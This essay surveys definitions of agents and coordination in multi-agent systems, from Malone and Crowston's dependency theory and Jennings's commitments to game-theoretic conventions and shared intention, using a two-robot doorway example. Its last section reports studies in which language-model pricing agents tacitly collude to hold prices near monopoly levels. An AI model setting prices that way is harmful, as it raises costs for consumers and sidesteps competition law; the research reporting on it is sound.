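# Defining coordination and intelligence in multi-agent systems

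## Multi-agent systems and what an operational definition must do

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-makers, or agents, whose actions affect one another. Examples include warehouse robots that share aisles, drivers at a junction, and AI programs that split a coding job. People who build or study such systems often describe them as "coordinated", and sometimes as "collectively intelligent", but neither term has an agreed definition. This does little harm in casual use, but it becomes a problem when somebody has to test a group of robots for coordination, compare two teams of programs, or certify a swarm as safe, because the verdict may depend on which definition the tester chose.

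### How wide the definitions run

Even "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a broad definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook: "An agent is just something that acts". It also quotes a narrower one from Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, who say an autonomous agent must also sense its environment and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda".

In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave the classic definition of an agent in multi-agent research. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) presents it as a computing system that sits in an environment and can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Four properties usually go with the definition: autonomy (the agent runs without direct human intervention), reactivity (it responds to changes in good time), proactivity (it takes the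 initiative towards its goals) and social ability (it interacts with other agents or with people). Botti's simplest example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heater on or off.

Some definitions of an agent exclude thermostats. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum criteria. An agent's actions must change its environment measurably and persistently, it must pursue goals by planning over several steps, and it must keep some representation of its environment from one interaction to the next. A thermostat meets the first criterion by warming the room, but it fails the other two because it does not plan or keep a record. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a similar, deliberately restrictive definition. It requires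 goals, memory and a "policy generator", a component that works out how to act, whereas an ordinary computer process just has a program to run.

This variation carries over to definitions of a multi-agent system. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system of "multiple independent interactive decision makers", and lists a person, a robot, a language model, a satellite and a manipulator's finger among the possible agents. By that definition, a single robot hand can be a multi-agent system if each finger has its own controller. Botti adds the condition that no agent can reach the overall objective alone. Read literally, this would exclude two robots in one building if either could do all the work. Botti's condition fits the field's original metaphor, which Wooldridge (2026) describes in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the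 Era of LLMs* as a team of experts who cooperate on a problem too hard for any one of them. Wooldridge adds that the field later widened to everything that arises when several AI systems interact.

The field now includes rivals as well as teammates, so a definition of coordination must distinguish it from cooperation, collaboration and competition. Roughly, agents coordinate when they fit their actions together, whatever their individual goals. They cooperate when they act to help another agent or serve a common goal, and collaborate when they work more closely together on a single task or product. They compete when they pursue goals that they cannot all reach. Usage varies, and Sun and colleagues treat cooperation and collaboration as forms of coordination or as ways to achieve it. But agents can coordinate while competing, as tennis players do when they change ends on schedule, and they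 can cooperate but coordinate badly, as when two polite people in a corridor step aside the same way.

### New labels and old terms

The spread of large language models since 2023 has led companies to speak of "agentic AI", and sometimes of "multiagentic" systems. Botti complains that these are new names for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems, which researchers had studied for decades. One example, from IBM, is an "agentic" smart home in which an overall system pursues energy efficiency by directing a thermostat agent, a lighting agent and several appliance agents, which is a multi-agent system in the old sense. Newcomers who do not know the old name do not find the old research, and may solve the same problems again. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agree that the terms are buzzwords, but also see an "implicit renegotiation" of what an agent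 is. Older agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer had written out, while language-model agents draw on knowledge from their training that nobody can easily inspect.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint to Botti's. Botti objects to giving old things new names, while they object to applying an old name, "multi-agent system", to things that do not deserve it. They argue that in many of these language-model systems, a prompt scripts each model's role and a central program passes the outputs around, and that several amount to a majority vote. They found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, in a literature that one list puts at more than 1,400 articles. They also report the opposing view that a simple central orchestrator is enough to coordinate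 complex work and that the models need no special training in dealing with one another. Both complaints can be right about different systems. An orchestrated pipeline may be good software even if it is unclear whether it contains several agents or one.

Companies and regulators have not settled what "agent" means either. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the definitions used by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", describes what the user gets, while Anthropic's describes what controls the steps, namely language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent note that "agent" may refer to a program that calls a tool, one that pursues a long objective or one that adapts over time, though each needs a different kind of test. The European Union's AI Act does not define the word. *AI Agents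 Under EU Law* (2026) explains this as a deliberate choice, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. Singapore's framework for agentic AI offers a definition, systems that plan across multiple steps towards specified objectives "using AI agents", but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that the framework still lacks a generally acceptable account of what an agent is.

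This difficulty dates back to at least 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings remarked that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for their community just as "what is intelligence?" was for mainstream AI (quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025).

### Constructs, proxies and thermometers

A tester cannot observe coordination between robots, or the intelligence of a team, directly and has to infer it from something visible. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that researchers postulate in people and expect to show up in how they perform on tests.

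Temperature is an easier example. Before thermometers, people knew only that some objects felt hotter than others. Heat makes mercury expand, so the height of a mercury column can serve as a proxy for temperature, which means a measurable quantity used in place of the construct. An operational definition goes further and defines the word by the measurement procedure, so that temperature is whatever number a mercury thermometer shows when someone uses it as prescribed. The physicist Percy Bridgman took the strong view in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) records.

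The strong view becomes difficult to maintain once there are two instruments. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, tabulates the readings of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury read 50, the alcohol read 44 and the water 26. Inferring a temperature *X* from the height of a liquid *Y* requires a law *X* = *f*(*Y*), and no experiment can check *f* directly, because the experimenter would already have to know *X*. Bridgman answered that, strictly, two procedures give two concepts. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no point in asking whether a measurement method is valid, because it is valid by definition.

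Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct, and it matters only if the construct is taken to be more than the procedure used to measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which is about tests of language models, lists some of the relevant evidence. The tasks in a test should cover all the important aspects of the property (content validity). Scores should correlate with tests of similar properties (convergent validity) and not with tests of different ones (discriminant validity). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against "narrow proxies" that are easy to score, and names two ways a measure can go wrong. For example, if a tester measures coordination among robots by counting messages, the count misses any coordination that works without messages (construct underrepresentation). It also goes up when a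 bad radio link makes the robots send everything twice (construct-irrelevant variance).

Research on groups of language models often lacks a measure of the behaviour it reports. La Malfa and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interaction and that no member has by itself. Only a few defined clear metrics. Most described the behaviour in words and reported the most notable cases. Such descriptions give other researchers nothing definite to check, although La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the defence that biologists and economists also study emergence largely by observation.

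### Three demands on a definition

Cronbach and Meehl explain why people came to trust thermometers, even though a column of liquid does not look like hotness. Their reasons give three requirements for any usable definition of coordination or intelligence.

An operational definition should sort the clear cases correctly. Nobody would have accepted the mercury column as a measure of temperature if it had not generally risen with felt heat. Similarly, a definition of coordination is bad if it excludes a string quartet playing in time or includes strangers asleep in different cities. But once a measure has proved successful, it can justify reclassifying some of the clear cases. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the Binet scale, an early intelligence test. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and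 three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, psychologists would keep the score and look for whatever had held the child back or misled the teachers.

Two testers who apply an operational definition to the same system should reach the same verdict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this inter-rater reliability and distinguishes it from construct validity. The nineteenth-century physicist Henri Victor Regnault made a similar demand of thermometers, requiring all instruments of one type to give the same reading in the same circumstances. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass showed 354 and one of crystal showed 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other. But agreement does not make a measure right. Two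 testers who both count messages will agree, but they may be measuring how much the robots communicate rather than whether they coordinate.

Finally, the definition should support predictions in new conditions. Samples of the same material melt at nearly the same thermometer reading, so someone who knows the reading can predict what will melt. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A counsellor usually has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, which requires a more general idea, anxiety. Anyone who certifies robots must likewise predict their behaviour in untested situations. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, illustrates the difficulty by comparing emergent behaviour to a specification that reads "surprise me".

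A single definition may not be able to meet all three demands. Counting collisions leaves testers little to disagree about, but having no collisions in a quiet building may not help predict what will happen in a busy one. A definition based on the agents' intentions might classify everyday cases better, but testers could disagree about what a robot intends.

### Two robots and a door

A small example tests every definition. Two delivery robots work in the same building, and their routes cross at a door wide enough for one. In a month of video, they take turns through the door and never collide. There are at least five possible explanations, and the video alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

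- Version A: the robots exchange messages. Each announces its approach by radio, and they settle which goes first.
- Version B: both robots follow the same fixed rule, for instance that the one coming from the north goes first. They send no messages.
- Version C: a central scheduler directs them. It tells each robot when to go and when to wait.
- Version D: preset timers move them. One robot goes through on the hour and the other at half past, and neither senses the other.
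- Version E: they rarely arrive together. Nothing in either robot deals with the case where they do.

The definition of "agent" already matters here. The robots in version D act, which is enough for Russell and Norvig. But a machine that moves by the clock alone would fail Bent's criteria, so two such machines would not be a multi-agent system. In version C, the scheduler is arguably the only decision-maker, and Sun and colleagues require several independent ones.

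All the versions produce the same month of video, but they would behave differently in new conditions. If a trolley blocks one robot for half an hour, the timers in version D keep running and the two robots may meet in the doorway. If the number of deliveries triples, version E loses the light traffic that kept the robots apart. A dead radio could disrupt version A, a third robot that follows a different rule could disrupt version B, and a crashed scheduler could disrupt version C.

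A tester who watches only the door has grounds to call all five versions coordinated. A tester who reads the robots' programs might accept only A, B and C, or perhaps only A. In which versions, if any, does the intelligence belong to the pair of robots rather than to the engineer who set the timers or wrote the rule?

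## Coordination as managing dependencies between activities

The two delivery robots need to coordinate only because they share a door. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". A dependency exists when how one activity goes constrains or affects another, and without dependencies there is nothing to coordinate. Ossowski and Omicini (2002), in *Coordination knowledge engineering*, considered this definition perhaps the most widely accepted in AI.

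Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, a retrospective on the 1994 paper, point out that the definition names the cause of the need to coordinate rather than the results of coordination. It would also be natural to define coordination by its results, because people often notice it only when it is missing, for example when they wait for hours on a runway because the airline cannot find a gate. The 1994 definition also places dependencies between tasks, whereas several older definitions placed them between people or departments. If a manager hands one robot's deliveries to a human courier, the dependency at the door remains, and an analyst can ask how the new pair will handle it.

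### The main kinds of dependency

Malone and Crowston list common dependencies and, for each, some processes that can manage it. They do not claim that the list is complete.

Activities may need the same limited resource. If three workers in a workshop need one machine, they can use it in order of arrival, follow preassigned time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it.

In a producer/consumer dependency, one activity makes something that another uses. For example, a car designer draws a part, and an engineer then plans how to manufacture it. The engineer cannot start until the drawing is ready and so needs to be notified, which can happen when the drawing arrives in the engineer's in-box. The drawing also has to reach the engineer and be in a usable form, which a common standard can ensure. Crowston and colleagues analyse restaurants this way. Cooking produces what the customer eats,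 and the waiter manages that dependency by taking the order, so that the food suits the customer, and by carrying the plate to the table. A terminal at the table could do part of the waiter's job.

Some activities must happen at the same time, and people manage this by scheduling a meeting. Other activities must not overlap. For example, if two computer processes read the same bank balance, each adds a deposit and each writes back its own total, one deposit is lost. Synchronisation prevents this by making one process wait until the other has finished.

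Finally, several activities may be subtasks of one goal. Usually, a manager or programmer decomposes the goal into subtasks and assigns them. The process can also start with the activities, when people realise that what they already do could together serve a new goal.

The robots' door fits two of these descriptions, since it is a shared resource and the robots must not pass through it simultaneously. Malone and Crowston accept that one situation may allow several descriptions. Under either description, their processes match the explanations for the month of video quite closely. Version B (north goes first) is a priority order, version C (the scheduler) is a managerial decision, and version D (the timers) is a set of preassigned slots. In version A, the robots settle the order by radio. Only version E has a dependency that nothing manages, so under the definition A to D are coordinated and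 E is not. However, a tester has to know the mechanism to apply the definition.

### Ten earlier definitions

An appendix to the 1994 paper lists ten earlier definitions of coordination. The table shortens them, keeps their original order, and classifies them by what each requires. The first five come from the US National Science Foundation in 1989, and the next three from Holt, Curtis and Singh. The ninth is Malone's from 1988, and Malone and Crowston used the last in 1991. Some of the classifications depend on how strictly one reads the definitions.

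| Coordination is... | Goals? | Communication? | More than one actor? | Good result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the operation of complex systems made of components | No | No | No | No |
| the emergent behaviour of individuals who make complex decisions | No | No | Yes | No |
| information processing among communicating entities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| joint efforts of communicating actors towards mutually defined goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
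| networks of human action and commitments that communications technology enables | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| putting purposeful actions together into larger purposeful wholes | Yes | No | No | No |
| activities that keep a work product consistent or manage dependencies in the workflow | No | No | No | Arguably |
| harmonious adjustment of individual efforts towards a larger goal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
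| extra information processing that several connected actors do and one actor with the same goals would not | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No |
| working together | No | No | Yes | No |

Seven of the ten definitions require more than one actor, but only four require goals and three clearly require communication. Whether a system counts as coordinated therefore depends on the definition. If coordination requires communication, the robots in version B are not coordinating, because they follow a rule without communicating. If it requires harmony, two robots that negotiate over the radio and then collide were not coordinating at all. Under most of the definitions, a tester could say that they coordinated badly.

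The 1994 definition requires actors, since somebody has to perform the activities, but it doesn't require communication or a good result. Malone and Crowston let the analyst choose what counts as an actor. In muscular coordination, for example, the actors are parts of a single body. They are less clear about whether coordination requires a goal. In one passage, they treat some overall goal or standard of evaluation as necessarily implied by the definition, while in a later one they call it "often useful" to identify such a standard. The stricter reading seems better, because it is hard to say what managing a dependency would mean if no outcome were preferable to any other.

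### Jennings's commitments and conventions

The main rival account within distributed AI, the branch of AI concerned with systems of several problem-solving programs, had appeared a year earlier in Jennings (1993). *Commitments and conventions* also begins with interdependence, and one of its examples is two mobile robots that try to leave through a narrow exit at once. But it treats coordination as a process inside each agent, which reasons about its own actions and the expected actions of others to try to make the whole group act coherently.

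Jennings hypothesizes that all coordination mechanisms reduce to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something, which lets other agents plan around it. A convention is a policy for reconsidering commitments when circumstances change. (Game theorists use the word differently, for a regularity that people follow because others do.) Under one of his sample conventions, meant for agents with little communication bandwidth, an agent drops a commitment once it has fulfilled it, finds it impossible or no longer has the motive for it. If the agent drops a commitment it hasn't fulfilled, it tells the agents whose goals cannot succeed without that commitment, but tells those that would merely have benefited only if there is enough bandwidth. If one robot at the door commits to going first and then gets stuck behind a trolley, the convention determines whether it tells the waiting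 robot.

Keeping the two parts separate lets researchers vary one while holding the other fixed. Jennings cites experiments in which Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that differed in how readily they reconsidered their plans. Agents that never reconsidered did best and the most cautious did worst, but fairly sophisticated conventions became more valuable when the environment changed quickly.

Jennings argues that an outside observer cannot, in general, tell whether agents have coordinated. Suppose one robot chooses exit 1 because it sees another heading for exit 2. If the second robot is only fetching something near exit 2 and means to leave by exit 1, the two get in each other's way, even though the first took the second into account. Coherent behaviour can also arise without coordination. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same tree when it starts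 to rain, each just to stay dry. A dance company could make the same movements because the choreography calls for them. Jennings concludes that researchers should study the agents' mental states (their beliefs, goals and commitments), though he admits that the exact make-up of those states is disputed.

This account deals well with the dancers, but it is harder to apply to simple robots. Jennings allows a designer to fix a convention in advance, and he counts "social laws" such as traffic rules as coordination because each programmer is committed to building an agent that obeys them. If the programmer's commitment is enough, version B qualifies, and version D seems to qualify too, since an engineer set its timers. If the robots themselves must do the reasoning, only version A clearly qualifies. The claim that every mechanism reduces to commitments is much easier to defend if anyone's commitments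 count, but then it excludes very little.

### What the inclusive definition lets in

Malone and Crowston deliberately chose an inclusive definition so that ideas could move between fields that study similar problems under different names, including economics, computer science, organisation theory and biology. For instance, computer scientists had already borrowed competitive bidding from markets to divide work among processors. Models of task assignment from the design of distributed computer systems had later helped explain how human firms are organised. A definition that required human intentions or shared goals would have ruled out many of these comparisons.

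A drawback of this definition is that it also covers competition. Malone and Crowston treat cooperation, collaboration and competition as different ways of managing dependencies. Their clearest example is a market, where buyers and sellers each pursue their own benefit and together can produce a coherent allocation of resources that none of them planned. An observer can judge the market by how well it serves consumers, even if no trader cares about that. Oddly, the same reasoning implies that two robots racing for a door are coordinating if the loser waits, because they are using a first come, first served rule. An economist may accept that classification, but a safety inspector would probably also want to know that the robots raced.

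The definition also leaves open who must manage the dependencies. Ossowski and Omicini distinguish between subjective and objective coordination. In subjective coordination, an agent deals, from its own point of view, with others whose actions affect its goals. In objective coordination, a designer shapes the agents' interactions from outside so that the system meets the designer's goals. The timers in version D are purely objective coordination, and a tester who reports only that the robots are "coordinated" leaves out that neither can respond to the other.

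Recent work on language models tends to treat coordination as something the designer specifies. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) defines it as a layer of the system's specification that fixes who may send messages to whom, who decides, when the agents synchronise and how the system combines their outputs. An engineer can finish coordination in this sense before any agent has run, whereas Jennings would look for it in what the agents do once they are running.

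Defining coordination as "managing dependencies" also provides no scale for measuring how coordinated a system is. Malone and Crowston suggest judging a process by criteria such as speed, accuracy and cost, and warn that more coordination is not always worthwhile. Their review of earlier models shows that such criteria can conflict, so they do not yield a single degree of coordination. Centralised schemes for assigning tasks had low coordination costs but were vulnerable when a processor failed, while decentralised markets were robust but expensive. Counting the managed dependencies would not work either, because the count depends on how the analyst divides the work into activities. An analyst may treat a manufacturing division as one activity or each station on its assembly line as a separate one, and Malone and Crowston say there is no single right choice.

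Crowston and colleagues concede that the theory is not presented in a form that is easy to test. Of the 232 publications they examined that cited it, about half only mentioned it, 63 used only the definition, and 46 made some use of the list of dependencies and processes. The definition has succeeded as a shared vocabulary, but most of the publications that cited it did not use it for detailed analysis.

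### Socio-technical congruence

Software engineers have tried to measure the same idea as socio-technical congruence, the degree to which the coordination that takes place in a project matches the coordination its dependencies require. Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb showed in *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006) how to compute the required coordination from a project's archives.

In the calculation, matrix *A* records which developers work on which files, and matrix *D* records which files depend on one another, with each file counted as dependent on itself. The product *ADA*ᵀ shows how strongly each pair of developers is linked. If Ana changes one file and Ben changes another that depends on it, they are linked and need to coordinate. Researchers compare the linked pairs with records of who communicated, such as issue-tracker comments or chat logs. If ten pairs are linked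 and the records show that seven of them communicated, congruence is 0.7. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* (2008) notes that the original version of the measure treated all links as equal, so a pair with one trivial dependency counted as much as a pair whose work was highly interdependent.

In a large software project, Cataldo and colleagues found that coordination requirements changed rapidly and often crossed team boundaries, which a fixed organisation chart would not show. Development took less time where congruence was higher, and the most productive developers moved towards higher congruence over time. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, then studied two companies, one with 114 developers working on a new data-storage system and the other with 380 working on a mature system for cars.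 In both companies, gaps between required and actual coordination were associated with more software failures, and higher congruence was associated with higher productivity.

Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) studied 25 large open-source projects in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* and got a very different result. They measured congruence by counting small patterns in which developers who worked on the same file, or on related files, also communicated on mailing lists or issue trackers. They found no relation between congruence and either the number of bugs or churn (how much code developers keep changing), in the same period or after a delay. Any influence was orders of magnitude smaller than that of other factors.

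Mauerer and colleagues allow that congruence may matter for other outcomes, or at the level of whole teams and components. They did not test developers' productivity, so that finding stands and the conflict is only over quality. Perhaps congruence reduces failures in companies but not in open-source projects, or perhaps the two calculations called congruence measure different things. Until somebody applies both calculations to the same projects, a high congruence score is weak evidence that a project's software will be reliable.

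Congruence, like a count of robots' messages, misses coordination that happens without communication. Two developers on either side of a stable, well-documented interface may not need to talk, because the interface standardises how their work fits together, and standardisation is one of the coordination processes Malone and Crowston list. Congruence would still record a gap between them. The robots in version B of the door example would score zero, although their rule works perfectly. Teams of AI agents leave similar records of messages and files, but to measure congruence in them, or in robots, a tester would also have to log the rules and schedules that engineers had built in beforehand.

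## Coordination as matching choices or sharing an intention

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It starts from the choices open to each party and how much each values the possible results, rather than from activities, as Malone and Crowston's definition does. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no markings. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. Each cell in the table gives the first driver's payoff, followed by the second driver's.

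| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, because a driver who switched sides alone would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin, but then they pass safely only half the time and average 0.5 each. On this view, the drivers coordinate if they end up in one of the two good equilibria, however they got there.

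The payoffs give the drivers no reason to prefer either side. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists now call a focal point. He asked a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would work equally well if both people went there, but each student could expect a stranger to think of the station. Focal points depend on who is choosing, so Grand Central may not help two tourists who have never heard of it.

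### Lewis's conventions

People who face the same problem every day can rely on precedent instead. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on this idea in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if, every time the situation arises:

1. everyone conforms to it;
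2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some alternative, as long as all but one did, where nobody could follow both regularities at once.

All of this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Keeping right satisfies the definition because keeping left would have served as well, while eating fails it because it has no such alternative. The fourth condition goes beyond Nash equilibrium, since a driver who keeps right not only loses by switching but also wants the other drivers not to switch.

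At the delivery robots' door, the robots must do different things, since one has to go and the other has to wait, and each would presumably rather go first. Version B solves this problem with the rule that the robot from the north goes first, though "south first" would have worked too. The outcome in version B is therefore coordinated. But the rule is a convention in Lewis's sense only if the robots have expectations and preferences, and it is hard to see what a machine that only executes a rule expects.

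Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf's account of convention suits version C (the scheduler) better. They treat conventions as correlated equilibria, in which the players tie their choices to a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for not meeting. If they randomise separately, each averages at most 2/3 in equilibrium, because they often miss each other. If both follow the same coin toss, each averages 3/2. The scheduler in version C serves as a shared signal, like the coin, and so do the timers in version D as long as the clocks agree.

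Several philosophers think that Lewis's account requires people to know or believe too much. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional, and Burge thinks it is arbitrary because the members could have learned a different one with about the same effort, whatever they believe. This makes it easier to count simple robots as having conventions, because an engineer could have written "south first" just as easily. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore object to the common-knowledge condition. Margaret Gilbert objects to the requirement that everyone, or nearly everyone, conform, since a convention of sending thank-you notes can exist even if few people still follow it.

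A convention helps only those who share it, which is one reason AI teams that train together can fail with new partners.

### The runners and the dancers

Jennings borrowed his example of people running from the rain and dancers making the same movements from a 1990 paper by John Searle, who used it to argue that acting together requires a special kind of intention. In Searle's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses, everyone runs to a shelter in the middle of the park. Each runner intends only "I am running to the shelter". Each dancer intends that too, but only as part of a group intention such as "we are performing this part of the piece", which Searle calls a we-intention.

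Searle places a we-intention in the mind of each participant, not in a group mind, and argues that it cannot be reduced to ordinary intentions and beliefs. Suppose that every graduate of a business school has read Adam Smith and believes that selfish behaviour benefits everyone. Each intends to do their part to help humanity by getting rich, and believes that the others will do the same, but they are not acting together. Requiring each to intend to do their part in a shared activity would not help, because shared activity is what the account is supposed to explain.

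Searle's account has the odd consequence that a person can have a we-intention alone. Someone who tries to help push a stalled car may think "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only leaning on it to stretch before a run. So a theory of acting together also has to specify how the participants' intentions relate, and Searle says little about that.

Michael Bratman's theory does specify it, using only ordinary intentions. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that *they* paint it, and that they do so because of both people's intentions, so the intentions interlock. Each also intends that their detailed plans mesh. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other purple, they do not yet share an intention. Each believes that they will succeed if both keep their intentions, and each would drop the intention if the other did. Their plans and actions are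 mutually responsive, so if one starts on the back wall, the other can take the front. All of this is common knowledge between them. They need not have the same reasons; for example, rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

Bratman (2008) also explains why a game-theoretic equilibrium is not enough for shared intention. When two strangers on a pavement avoid bumping into each other, their movements may well be in equilibrium, and this may be common knowledge between them, yet they are not walking together as two friends would be. Even a perfect Lewis convention can therefore exist without shared intention.

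### Can a record of movements settle it?

The shelter case supports a stronger claim about testing:

1. The runners and the dancers make the same movements.
2. The dancers are coordinated and the runners are not.
3. If coordination consisted only of movements, groups that made the same movements would be equally coordinated.
4. So coordination does not consist only of movements, and no record of movements can settle whether a group is coordinated.

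The argument is valid, but a game theorist can reject the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy itself says that the runners may show some coordination, since they tend not to collide. On this view, both groups coordinate, but only the dancers act together. This seems right as a point about words, and it means that Lewis and Bratman are mostly defining different things. A tester asked to certify "coordination" still has to find out which of the two the client wants.

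The first premise is true only of one afternoon. If the rain stopped halfway, the runners would probably slow down, while the dancers would finish the piece. If a dancer fell, the others might change their steps. So even if the argument works, it applies only to a record of what happened, not to every experiment a tester could run. Bratman's mutual responsiveness could be tested by blocking one participant and seeing whether the other adjusts. But a programmer could write rules that make a robot adjust in all the tested cases, and someone who thinks coordination requires real intentions could still say that the robot has none. Some philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe would object to the appeal to a hidden inner state, because they understand intention through intentional action rather than as a separate psychological attitude.

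A more practical objection is that the intention account excludes ants and simple robots. Ants carrying a large insect back to the nest adjust to one another's pulls, but it is implausible that each ant intends that *they* carry it, let alone that this is common knowledge among them. The same is true of the robots in version B. Even the robots in version A, which negotiate by radio, may represent only their own routes and not a joint task. Engineers would have little use for the intention account because it would exclude almost every existing swarm.

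Bratman has a partial answer, because he offers his conditions as sufficient for shared intention, not necessary. An ant that fails them might share an intention in some simpler way, but someone would have to explain how. A defender of Searle could accept the result and say that ants coordinate only as the runners do. This is consistent, but it leaves engineers to use the game-theoretic definition for nearly everything they build.

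The account may also be too strict for people. Thousands of drivers and factories can together cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends and none could cause alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a joint action or just the sum of many separate ones. Competition lawyers face a similar question when every seller in a market charges a high price.

### Agreement and parallel pricing

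In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between competitors. It requires a "meeting of the minds", as Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, put it in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Two petrol stations that agree on a price break the law, but if one silently matches the price across the road, that is parallel conduct, which is generally lawful without proof of an agreement. As with the runners and the dancers, the behaviour could be the same in both cases, with the stations posting identical prices all year.

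When sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit deal, economists call it tacit collusion. Unlike matching in the driving game, both stations charging a high price is not an equilibrium in a single round, because either can gain today by undercutting the other. It can become one over many rounds if undercutting starts a price war that costs more than the extra sales bring in. The sellers also have to settle on the same high price out of many, a coordination problem much like Schelling's. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) notes that tacit collusion is largely legal, partly because economists have considered it very hard for people to achieve without communicating.

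Pricing algorithms give a reason to doubt that assumption. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told them to collude or to avoid price wars, and nobody told them that the rival was a program. They could communicate only through prices. Each agent wrote notes that it could read in the next round.

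The original runs used GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, in 21 runs of 300 rounds each. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price (the equilibrium of a single round) was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Over the last 50 rounds, the agents' average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The median was 1.72. Average profit per firm was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

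To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the GPT-4 runs to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by almost the same amount. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. The effect of the notes is too small to explain the whole result, but it suggests that expectations about the rival help keep prices high, as Lewis would predict. It does not show that the agents intend to raise prices *together*, which Bratman's account would require.

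The result depends on the market and on how firms set up the agents. In a similar experiment, Keppo, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026) found prices 22% above the competitive level when two agents both aimed for long-run profit. The gap fell to 10% when one agent aimed only for short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. It was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

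*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of deploying language model agents that set prices. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high when they played each other. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and occasionally gave a probability for each possible price, moved towards the competitive price level.

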